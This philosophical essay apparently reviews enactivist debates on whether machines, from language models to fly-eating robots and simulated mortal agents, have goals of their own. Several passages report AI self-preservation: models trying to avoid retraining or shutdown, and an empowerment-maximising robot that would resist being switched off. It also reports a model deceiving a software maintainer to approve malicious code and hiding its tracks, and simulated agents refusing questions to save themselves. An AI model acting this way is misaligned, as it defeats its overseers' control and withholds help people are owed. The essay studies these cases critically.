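Birhane and McGann (2024) reach the same verdict in *Large Models of What?*, but they start from language instead of survival. They reject two assumptions behind claims that the models have mastered language: that a language is a complete thing a model could capture, and that data could contain all of it. For them, language is something people do together, and it requires embodiment, participation and precariousness. When a man apologizes to a friend, both of them shape how the conversation goes, and he may make things worse and lose her. A model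 that apologizes has no friendship to lose. In their view, the values in an exchange with a model are those of its users and makers.

Some of their evidence comes from ChatGPT in 2023, but their main argument does not depend on it. More training data would give a model more records of conversations without giving it a stake in any conversation.

A system can, however, meet some of the three requirements without meeting the others. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) turns them into conditions for engineers and counts an artificial system as a linguistic agent only if it meets all three. Chat models without memory meet none. Language agents that act strategically but have no bodies meet the condition of participation, and models of self-producing systems meet the other two. By this standard, an artificial system can take part in a conversation before anything is at stake for it. The researchers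 propose to solve this by giving an artificial agent a mortal body.

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, the biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger (2023) argues more sweepingly that organisms can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, while an algorithm's goals always come from outside. He adds that a cell reads its DNA with enzymes it made by reading that DNA, so the "software" builds the "hardware" that runs it. Engineers keep software and hardware separate so that one computer can run many programs. A language model can therefore move to another machine without any change to its parameters, while a cell's genome could hardly work without a cell to read it.

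Jaeger also argues that organisms and algorithms inhabit different kinds of world. An organism lives in a large world, where information is scarce and ambiguous and it first has to work out what the problem is, while an algorithm exists in a small world of well-defined data. He infers that algorithms cannot handle ambiguity, use common sense, set goals or form new representations, and that artificial general intelligence is extremely unlikely in the current framework.

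This inference from what a system is to what it can do has not held up well. Jaeger wrote that there are no double meanings in a purely syntactic system, but Barandiaran and Almendros point out that language models can explain jokes. Newer agents also regularly work from vague requests. Jaeger could reply that these systems only mimic understanding, but if mimicry can succeed at these tasks, the lack of real understanding is no reason to expect failure.

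Jaeger also says that a language model cannot set goals because its task is, by definition, to complete phrases. The philosopher Maria Sekatskaya, who defends the opposite view of these systems, has a good answer in *Against Coercion* (2026). Sekatskaya argues that such criticisms confuse the training objective with the mechanism that training produces. Engineers write the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, but they do not write the concepts and rules that result. Similarly, evolution favored animals that left descendants, but the animals it produced mostly want food, warmth and sex.

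### Purposes from a history of selection

The comparison with evolution suggests a different theory of purpose. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Ruth Millikan held that a thing's function is whatever earlier things of its kind did that explains why it exists. Hearts pump blood and make thumping noises, but their function is to pump, because pumping helped their owners' ancestors survive and have offspring with hearts. A thing can have a function it rarely performs. The function of a sperm's tail is to get it to an egg, even though most sperm never reach one.

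Training might supply the right sort of history. The algorithm strengthens whatever in the network leads to better-scoring answers, so a mechanism that produces such answers is there because it did so in the past. Training repeatedly modifies one network rather than selecting among organisms that reproduce, but Millikan also allowed functions to arise through learning, which repeatedly modifies a single brain.

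On this view, a model can have purposes that nobody gave it. Sekatskaya notes that human raters tend to reward superficial formatting and apparent confidence. If so, some mechanism in the model may have the function of making answers sound confident, even though its designers and users wanted accuracy. This would refute the enactivist premise that every goal a system doesn't own comes from a designer, user or observer.

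Selection also explains some cases better than self-maintenance does. Spawning does nothing to keep a salmon alive, but salmon exist because their ancestors spawned. Other cases favor the enactivists. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and assembling, by chance, an exact copy of him. The copy has no history, so on Millikan's theory its heart has no function. Enactivists can say that the copy needs its heart as soon as it exists.

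Enactivists' main objection is that a function is not yet a goal of the whole system. A heart's function is to pump, but it does not want to pump. Likewise, showing that parts of a model have functions may not show that the model has a goal. But enactivists cannot dismiss training as a source of goals merely because people choose the rewards. Shepherds bred border collies to herd sheep for the shepherds' benefit, and the urge to herd is now the collies' own, so a goal can belong to an animal even if others selected for it. However, collies are living animals with other concerns, so the example does not show that selection would be enough to give a goal to something without such a life.

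### Goals from reward

The philosopher Patrick Butlin finds a better candidate for a goal of the whole system in reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards. In the simplest version, it keeps an estimate *V* of how good an action is and updates it after each reward *r*:

*V* ← *V* + *α*(*r* − *V*)

Here *α* sets how fast the system learns. If *V* is 2, *α* is 0.1 and the reward is 10, the new estimate is 2.8, and the system becomes more likely to choose that action again.

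In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024), Butlin argues that reinforcement learning systems can meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. A thermostat switches on the heating when the room cools, regardless of what happened when it did so before. A reinforcement learner produces an output because of what similar outputs led to in its own history, rather than in its ancestors'. Some learners also use a model of their surroundings to compare the likely results of different actions before choosing one. Butlin thinks we can reasonably call this acting for reasons.

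The argument applies less directly to a finished language model. Reinforcement learning shapes the model's parameters during training, but they are fixed by the time the public uses it. An agent built on the model can still respond to consequences within a task by trying one approach, reading the result and trying another, but what it learns this way lasts only as long as the text that records it.

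Enactivists will object that if the engineer reversed the sign of the reward, the system would pursue the opposite just as persistently. But scientists can do something similar to animals. In experiments from the 1950s and 1960s, rats learned to press a lever that electrically stimulated their brains, and some chose the lever over food even when starving. That choice is bad for the rat by a standard its metabolism sets. An artificial learner has no standard apart from its reward, so pursuing the reward cannot be bad for it in this way.

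This is a real difference, but it concerns what is good for the rat. The starving rat has the goal of pressing the lever, even though pressing it does nothing to keep the rat alive. So an animal can have a goal without benefiting from reaching it. Enactivists tend to treat having a goal and benefiting from it as one question, because the two coincide in a cell. They have a strong case that nothing is good or bad for a language model, and a weaker one that it has no goals in Butlin's sense. They could answer that the rat has goals only because it is alive, but that assumes the point in dispute.

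### Acting to continue and existing by acting

Some models seem to act to preserve themselves. In several experiments, models have tried to avoid retraining or shutdown. Sekatskaya concludes that current models already have a functional analogue of self-preservation, which is one of her conditions for digital agency. She is a functionalist, so she identifies a mental state by what it does in a system, whatever the system is made of. On her definition, a system values self-preservation if its internal states lead it along a course that requires its present functional organization to continue, whether or not it fears death.

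Taken literally, this condition is too easy to satisfy, because a washing machine halfway through its cycle is also on a course that requires it to stay intact. Sekatskaya also requires a system to track its own continuity as something its long-term goals depend on. Unlike a washing machine, some models apparently do this.

Even so, acting to continue is different from existing by acting, which Jonas attributed to organisms. A hare would still have to eat, breathe and replace its cells if every predator disappeared, but a model would have nothing left to do in order to continue if everyone who might delete or retrain it disappeared, at least until the disks wore out. Like the tortoise with the device that destroys its circuit, the model protects itself from a danger but does not produce what it protects. Its use does depend on what it does, since a company may withdraw a model that performs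 badly, but a withdrawn model can remain intact in storage, unlike an animal that has died.

Sekatskaya's order of explanation is also the reverse of Jonas's. She derives self-preservation from a system's other goals, since a system that wants something in the future has a reason to still exist then, whereas Jonas holds that an organism wants other things, such as food, because it must keep itself going. Sekatskaya's account therefore presupposes that the model has goals and cannot explain what makes them its own. To explain that, she would need an argument like Butlin's or Millikan's.

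It is also unclear what would be doing the preserving and what would be preserved. Sekatskaya holds that the best candidate for the subject is the virtual instance, the single run of a model in one conversation, which carries information forward from each step to the next. But that instance normally ends with the conversation, whether or not anyone retrains the model. In the experiments she relies on, the model reasoned about protecting its values, which retraining would change in later instances. This resembles a person writing a will more than an animal running from a predator. People who write wills have goals, and the model may too, but its behavior is poor evidence of an individual that keeps itself in existence.

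Sekatskaya does not claim that current models are full agents. For full agency, she also requires a system to initiate action, remain psychologically continuous over time, respond to reasons and have a stable personality. She says that most publicly available models do not initiate action, but that engineers are removing this limitation. Self-production is not among her conditions, so a future system could meet all of them and still fail the enactivist test.

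### Whose goals they are and what the system will do

Enactivists deny that language models have goals of their own, but this does not imply that the models will be incompetent, easy to stop or harmless. On the enactivist view, a torpedo has no goal of its own either, yet it can sink a ship. Barandiaran and Almendros complain that people who play down language models tend to blame most of the risks on others who overestimate them, and so overlook what the models can do.

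Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes a more recent case. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that, during a cybersecurity test, an unreleased Anthropic model invented several identities and tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. An enactivist can accept this report and add only that nothing was at stake for the model, but that would not have helped anyone predict what it did. For prediction, it makes sense to attribute to the model the goal of getting the code approved, whether or not the goal is its own.

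It is hard to say who is responsible in cases like this, because no particular person decided on the deception. Fourie tries to make the problem easier by asking what type of agency is in question. He distinguishes moral from legal agency, individual from collective, and human from non-human, which gives eight combinations. A competent adult is an individual human agent both morally and legally. A corporation is a collective, non-human legal agent, which can own property and be sued in its own name. Fourie is most interested in the individual, non-human legal agent, a status the law might one day give to some AI systems without treating them as moral agents.

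Fourie places enactivism at one end of the debate about whether machines can be agents, but his proposal does not conflict with enactivism. Courts hold corporations liable even though corporations have no metabolism, and without asking whether anything matters to them. Legal agency is a status that people confer for their own reasons, so a system could have it while having only assigned or derived purposes. Fourie presents legal agency as a possible addition to the responsibility of developers, owners and operators, not a replacement for it.

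## Machines built so that they can perish

A language model still exists if nobody ever runs it again, and enactivists take this as a reason to deny that anything matters to it. Some researchers have tried to build machines that have something to lose. Their proposals range from programs designed to keep a number high to robots that get electricity by digesting flies. In each case a designer at least partly decides what counts as failure, so it is unclear whether the norm belongs to the machine or to the designer.

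### Keeping options open

Froese and Ziemke had objected to robots whose values come from an engineer. Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, propose a value that does not mention any particular goal. They call it empowerment, and it measures how much an agent's actions could change what it senses afterwards. Let *A* be the agent's action and *S* what its sensors register next. Empowerment is then

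*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*),

where *I* is the number of bits of information that *S* carries about *A*, and the maximum is over all the ways of distributing choices among the available actions. If every action has a fixed result, *E* is simply the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart.

Suppose a robot on a grid can sense its position and can either stay put or move north, south, east or west. In open space its five actions have five different results, so *E* is about 2.3 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so only three results are possible and *E* is about 1.6 bits. At the bottom of a pit every action has the same result, so *E* is zero. A robot that maximizes empowerment will tend to avoid corners and pits, even though nobody has labeled them bad.

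Guckelsberger and Salge treat zero empowerment as the boundary of the agent's viability set, because an agent that can no longer influence anything cannot get itself out of trouble. They think empowerment also lets an agent rank situations even if it cannot be partly damaged. Their example is an agent crossing a narrow bridge in a high wind. It is equally intact in the middle and at the edge, but at the edge it is more likely to be blown off and lose its power to act. They conclude that sense-making does not strictly require adaptivity, although adaptivity is extremely useful.

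They also argue that an agent that keeps its empowerment above zero preserves its ability to keep doing so, and they compare this loop to autopoiesis. But they concede that maximizing empowerment cannot make an agent's existence precarious, so the danger has to come from something else. They assume that the agent has a boundary, without showing that it makes one.

These concessions leave little of the comparison with autopoiesis. A program that moves a cursor around a screen can have the same empowerment as the robot, 2.3 bits, and it loses none of its parts if the cursor gets stuck. A dormant bacterial spore can do almost nothing, yet it is alive. Empowerment therefore measures the ability to act, not continued existence. The instruction to maximize it also comes from the designer.

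### Staying within expected states

Other researchers look for an intrinsic norm in the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle. The principle starts from the observation that lasting systems keep returning to a limited range of states. Fish, for example, are nearly always in water. The principle defines the surprise of a sensory state *s* as −ln *p*(*s*), where *p*(*s*) is the probability of finding the system in that state. If a fish is in water 99.9% of the time, being in water has a surprise of about 0.001, and being on land about 6.9.

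An organism cannot calculate surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. It can instead reduce a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise, called free energy:

*F* = −ln *p*(*s*) + *D*

Here *D*, which is never negative, measures how far the organism's implicit estimate of those causes is from the best possible estimate. The organism can lower *F* by improving its estimate, or by acting so that it senses what it expects, which is called active inference. For instance, an animal that eats when it is hungry brings its blood sugar back to the expected level.

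In *A tale of two densities*, Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019) argue that active inference simply is "enactive inference". If they are right, the mathematics of active inference might show how a norm arises from a system's own persistence, and engineers could build machines that have such a norm.

The principle applies to too many things to do this alone. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) calls it "(almost) tautological" and compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which describes how things move without being a testable theory about any particular thing. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) give the example of two pendulums hanging from the same beam. Each affects the other by shaking the beam, until they swing in step. One can describe each pendulum as inferring the other's motion and minimizing free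 energy, but hardly anyone would say that it wants to keep time.

Kiverstein and his co-authors call this "mere" active inference. They contrast it with adaptive active inference, in which a system chooses between courses of action by the free energy it expects from each. A course of action scores well if it leads to sensations the system prefers or reduces its uncertainty about its surroundings. Their example is a simulated bacterium that Alexander Tschantz and colleagues built. It runs when it expects running to take it toward more food, and tumbles when running looks less promising. By tumbling, it also learns what tumbling does. Kiverstein and colleagues suggest that the bacterium can tell how well it is doing from changes in free energy, and that this amounts to adaptivity.

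The simulated bacterium responds to whether things are getting better or worse, which Egbert and colleagues' metabolic cells did not. But "better" here means closer to the sensations it prefers, and the model contains no metabolism that would make those sensations good for it. Kiverstein and colleagues offer the simulation as a model of sensorimotor autonomy, the kind that habits may have, and explicitly not of biological autonomy. They also say that the free energy principle needs enactivism to solve the problem of meaning.

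### Why some enactivists reject the free energy principle

Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022), in *Laying down a forking path*, think enactivism and the free energy principle are incompatible as they stand. The free energy principle separates a system from its surroundings by a Markov blanket, a set of variables whose state, once known, means we can learn nothing more about the inside by looking outside. Di Paolo and his colleagues object to the way some supporters treat this as a mathematical version of how a cell distinguishes itself from its surroundings. A cell has to produce its membrane, whereas a Markov blanket is a pattern of statistical independence that nothing in the system need have produced.

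Di Paolo and colleagues' deeper objection is that organisms, over their history, change which states are possible for them. A caterpillar turns into a butterfly, and a child learns to ride a bicycle. They define adaptivity as a change in the conditions that govern how an organism and its surroundings affect each other. The principle, however, assumes that a system settles into a steady state, in which the long-run probability of each of its states stays the same, and a system whose probabilities never change cannot adapt in this sense.

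Miguel Aguilera and colleagues studied simple linear systems and found that the mathematics of the free energy principle holds only if system and environment affect each other symmetrically. Enactivists require an agent to interact asymmetrically with its environment, so the mathematics would exclude the systems they care about.

Kiverstein and colleagues answer both objections by treating the mathematics as an idealization. A system that balances exploring with using what it already knows will keep moving between temporary patterns of activity, so its history can change it. It may violate the assumptions for a while and still satisfy them on average over a long period. They accuse the critics of expecting every feature of a model to correspond to something in the organism.

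An idealization is legitimate when what it leaves out makes little difference, as when a physicist ignores friction. On the enactivist account, agency consists in the changes that the steady state leaves out, so this idealization removes what it was supposed to explain. Kiverstein and colleagues say that the formal models they have in mind remain to be built, and such models could still answer the objection. But the models would not settle where a machine's norms come from, because the principle identifies the states a system is likely to occupy, and these can differ from the states that are good for it. For example, a person with a chronic illness may be in pain nearly every day without pain being one of their aims.

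### Penalties for an unhealthy machine

In reinforcement learning, engineers can make the reward depend on the machine's own condition. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) distinguish whether such a system can evaluate its own behavior from whether the standard it uses is its own. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. He and Rafiee think its agents do evaluate their own behavior, since they learn whether their actions turned out well. But someone else still writes the reward function. Rafiee and Sutton mention active inference and self-generated rewards for curiosity as steps toward standards of the agent's own, and conclude that nobody has yet achieved autonomy in the enactivist sense. They report no experiment and leave open whether a machine's self-maintenance would mean looking after its battery, hardware or learned skills.

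Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, reviews one way to bring the machine's condition into its reward. Interoception is the sensing of one's own internal state, such as hunger or a racing heart. An interoceptive machine would track variables such as charge, temperature and mechanical strain, each with a preferred range. In a simple version its reward is

*r* = *r*<sub>task</sub> − *λc*,

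where *c* is the penalty for variables outside their ranges and *λ* sets how much that penalty counts.

Suppose a delivery robot's battery is low, so that *c* is 10 if it keeps working and 0 if it recharges. Delivering a parcel earns 8 points and recharging earns none. If *λ* is 0.5, delivering is worth 8 − (0.5 × 10) = 3, so the robot keeps working. If *λ* is 1, delivering is worth 8 − (1 × 10) = −2, so the robot recharges. The battery is equally low in both cases, and the engineer's choice of *λ* determines whether the robot recharges or delivers the parcel. Candia-Rivera also describes a stricter design in which the body's needs set limits that no task can override, but the engineer chooses those limits too.

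Candia-Rivera's claims about these machines stay within what the design supports. The review uses "meaning" only for engineered relevance and denies that artificial systems have existential concern. Its case for interoception is that it could make machines more robust and better at handling uncertainty.

### An agent that talks for its life

In this scheme, a low battery leads only to a penalty. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* sets a stricter standard, calling an agent mortal if it can enter a state in which it can no longer act and from which nobody resets it. The paper outlines how to build such agents but does not test one. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, which appeared in August 2026, tests such an agent in a simulation. It builds on Birhane and McGann's view that language requires a body, participation and precariousness.

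The simulated agent starts with 350 points of health, which can only go down. In each round a partner asks it a question, and the agent can refuse in silence, refuse and appeal for protection, answer and appeal for protection, or answer and ask for protection as a fair exchange. Silence takes no health, a bare appeal takes a base amount of 0.25 points, and either kind of answer takes a base amount of 1.75. The environment then does 4 units of damage unless the partner protects the agent. As health falls, each unit of damage takes away more, up to twice as much near the end. An agent that always stayed silent would last about 61 rounds.

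The agent estimates how likely the partner is to protect it after each option and picks the option with the longest expected remaining life. Near full health, answering loses the agent 1.5 more points than refusing with an appeal, and protection prevents a loss of 4 points. The agent should therefore answer only if answering raises its chance of protection by more than 1.5/4, or 37.5 percentage points.

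An agent has to learn which partners respond to which approach. In one simulated society, partners who ask politely tend to reward appeals, while those with a businesslike manner tend to reward offers of exchange. In another, it is the other way around. After up to 60 rounds, agents from the two societies had learned opposite habits and applied them to new questions from strangers. The researchers then followed two groups of 200 experienced agents until they died. Agents lived longer when they used what they had learned about manners and individual partners than when they ignored those differences. The gain was about 1.4 rounds in one group and 1.6 in the other, or 5 to 6%.

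To find out what mortality contributes, the researchers continued each agent's life under three conditions. In the first, damage accumulated until the agent died. In the second, they restored its health after every round. In the third, its health never changed. The agents that could not die got points for winning protection instead. In all three conditions, choosing the right kind of answer raised the chance of protection by about 30 percentage points. That choice also left the agent healthier in the next round and helped it live longer, but only in the mortal condition.

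This last result was bound to happen, because an agent cannot carry damage into the next round if the researchers have just removed it. The similarity between the mortal and immortal agents is more informative. The immortal ones also learned whom to flatter and whom to bargain with, for the sake of points. Changes in health shifted the mortal agents' choices by only about 1.6 percentage points more than those of the immortal agents. The experiment shows that a program can use language to protect a variable, and that it behaves much the same when the variable is a score.

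Unlike a cell, the agent also cannot repair itself and can only slow its decline. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* concludes that the agent has linguistic agency under the paper's working definition. It describes self-production, and norms that come from a system's own organization, as a different and more demanding target.

The definition is also easy to meet. The paper identifies six earlier systems that satisfy it, including one in which four agents built on language models lose power every turn and shut down permanently when it runs out. The character in the game dies, but the language model behind it stays intact, and a researcher can use the same model to start another character.

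### Robots that eat

A physical machine can run out of energy without a programmer deciding that it should. Ioannis Ieropoulos, Chris Melhuish, John Greenman and their colleagues in Bristol built a series of robots called EcoBots that run on microbial fuel cells. Bacteria in these cells break down food and release electrons, which power the robot. The first EcoBot, from the early 2000s, used *E. coli* and refined sugar. EcoBot-II ran for 12 days on eight dead flies, one in each of its fuel cells. It moved toward light, measured the temperature and sent the readings by radio. Its fuel cells produced so little current that the robot had to store charge for minutes before each short burst of activity.

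People had to put the flies into EcoBot-II, and it could not get rid of its waste. EcoBot-III, from 2010, collected its own liquid food and water from dispensers and expelled what it could not digest. It had 48 small fuel cells and an artificial gut, and it kept going for seven days. But its builders prepared the arena and supplied the food, and the robot could not make or repair its motors, pumps or fuel cells.

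The builders of EcoBot-II described it as an artificial agent with a natural metabolism. That metabolism is real, but it belongs to the bacteria, which use the food to rebuild themselves while the robot takes some of the electrons. A person also depends on gut bacteria but has cells that metabolize as well. The EcoBots have a gut but no cells of their own. If the bacteria starve to death, the robot stops, but the same robot will run again once someone puts in a fresh culture, much like Grey Walter's tortoise after a night without power. So by the enactivist standard, the EcoBots contain systems with intrinsic purposes but are not clearly such systems themselves.

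### Robots that can tear

In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio argued that an intelligent machine should have the overarching goal of preserving itself, as organisms do through homeostasis, the regulation of the body's internal conditions. They noted that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. Engineers usually protect robots by making them hard, but Man and Damasio proposed building them from soft material filled with sensors, so that a robot could register stretching, heat or a tear as a change in its own condition. They suggested that such a machine might come to have an equivalent of feelings and might care about what it does.

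Man and Damasio did not build the robot they proposed. In 2022 they and Hartmut Neven tested a related idea in software. A neural network learned to classify images of handwritten digits or clothing, and its classifications could speed up or slow down its own learning. A wrong classification could therefore damage the network's ability to classify. When the researchers kept changing which label went with which image, this vulnerable network adapted better than ordinary ones, and its advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest.

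The soft robot is more plausibly at risk than the agent with 350 points of health. A nail through its skin does real damage, whether or not the software registers it. But a balloon can tear too, and nothing matters to a balloon. For Man and Damasio, the difference is that the robot regulates its own condition. Enactivists will then ask where the goal of that regulation comes from.

### Who writes the death condition

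The simplest objection to all these machines is that they repeat the mistake made with the robot that had a hunger input. Programmers attach the word "death" to the number zero in the simulated agent, just as an engineer attached the word "hunger" to a number in the robot. If the programmers deleted the line that ends the agent's life, the program would carry on with a health of zero. The threat exists only because they added it to something that would otherwise have lasted. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* itself grants that the labels "damage" and "death" do not confer agency.

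Defenders can reply that natural selection also set the limits of *E. coli* from outside, and that enactivists still grant the bacterium norms of its own.

This is a good reply to any argument based on who set the limit, but the objection does not need to mention designers. *E. coli* dies at 70 degrees because the proteins that keep it alive lose their shape. Saving it would require building the cell out of different proteins, since there is no separate rule to delete. The useful test is therefore whether the system would still end if nobody had written a rule to end it.

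| System | What ends it | Would it end without a rule that says so? | Does it rebuild what it loses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated mortal agent | Health reaches zero | No | No |
| EcoBot-III | Its bacteria starve | It stops, but can restart | The bacteria do, the robot does not |
| Soft robot, as proposed | Its body fails | Yes | No |
| Bacterium | Its metabolism fails | Yes | Yes |

Software can pass this test, as the glider in the Game of Life shows. But passing the test is not enough, because the balloon also passes it.

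Suppose someone reverses the soft robot's control program, so that it seeks out nails. It will soon destroy itself, and no process in it will be working to preserve it. A bacterium with a mutation that makes it swim toward poison may die just as quickly, but until then its enzymes go on repairing its membrane and replacing its proteins. The bacterium's behavior therefore conflicts with its own self-maintenance. The robot still lacks such self-maintenance, so its behavior conflicts only with what its designers wanted.

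This gives enactivists a reason to care whether a machine makes its own parts. A system that produces itself has a standard that stays the same when its behavior changes, so its behavior can be a mistake by that standard. A machine that constantly rebuilt itself would have such a standard, regardless of who designed it. But this does not show that what keeps a system going is good for it, which is the gap in the 2002 argument.

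Enactivists no longer agree that a machine would need a mortal body to make sense of anything. Froese, who helped write the 2009 principles, now argues that the leading language models are already a nonbiological form of sense-making, embodied through technology. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* cites his 2026 paper on the subject but does not take a side.

### Would such a machine do as people ask?

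Guckelsberger and Salge point out that a robot that maintains its empowerment would try to stop people from switching it off, because a robot that is off cannot influence anything, even with a full battery, and so has zero empowerment. As with language models, this prediction does not depend on whether the robot has purposes of its own.

The simulated agents in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* show a milder form of the problem. When partners asked them questions, experienced agents answered only about 70% of the time. They refused the rest because answering would have used up more life than it was likely to restore. The researchers want to study whether people would accept such refusals, and how people might negotiate with such machines or govern them.

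Others hope that vulnerability will make machines kinder. Man and Damasio suggested that a robot with feelings could behave well if its feelings depended on those of others, so that it would feel bad when they did. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, which Damasio co-wrote, tries to derive concern for others from self-preservation:

1. A mortal agent that wants to last must keep its future options open.
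2. Other agents can widen or narrow those options, and cooperation often opens up more of them than conflict does.
3. An agent that is part of the world has no fixed line between itself and its surroundings. It may come to treat reliable partners as extensions of itself.
4. Protecting its partners' options is then a way to protect its own.

The argument is plausible for agents that need each other over a long period, and the paper limits it to such cases. But it gives the agent no reason to help those who cannot help it. The paper mentions care of the elderly as a use for these machines, and a patient with advanced dementia can do very little for a robot. A person who can switch the robot off narrows its options simply by having that power. Step 3 might extend the robot's concern to such patients, but it relies on reliability and coordination, which a confused patient cannot offer. The direct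 link between feelings that Man and Damasio suggested would cover the patient, but designers would then be building in the robot's concern for others.

A machine with needs of its own could still be useful. Sheepdogs herd sheep well even though they get hungry and tired, and shepherds accept that a dog will sometimes stop. Engineers who want a machine that never stops for its own sake would have to let its tasks override its needs, as the delivery robot does when *λ* is low.
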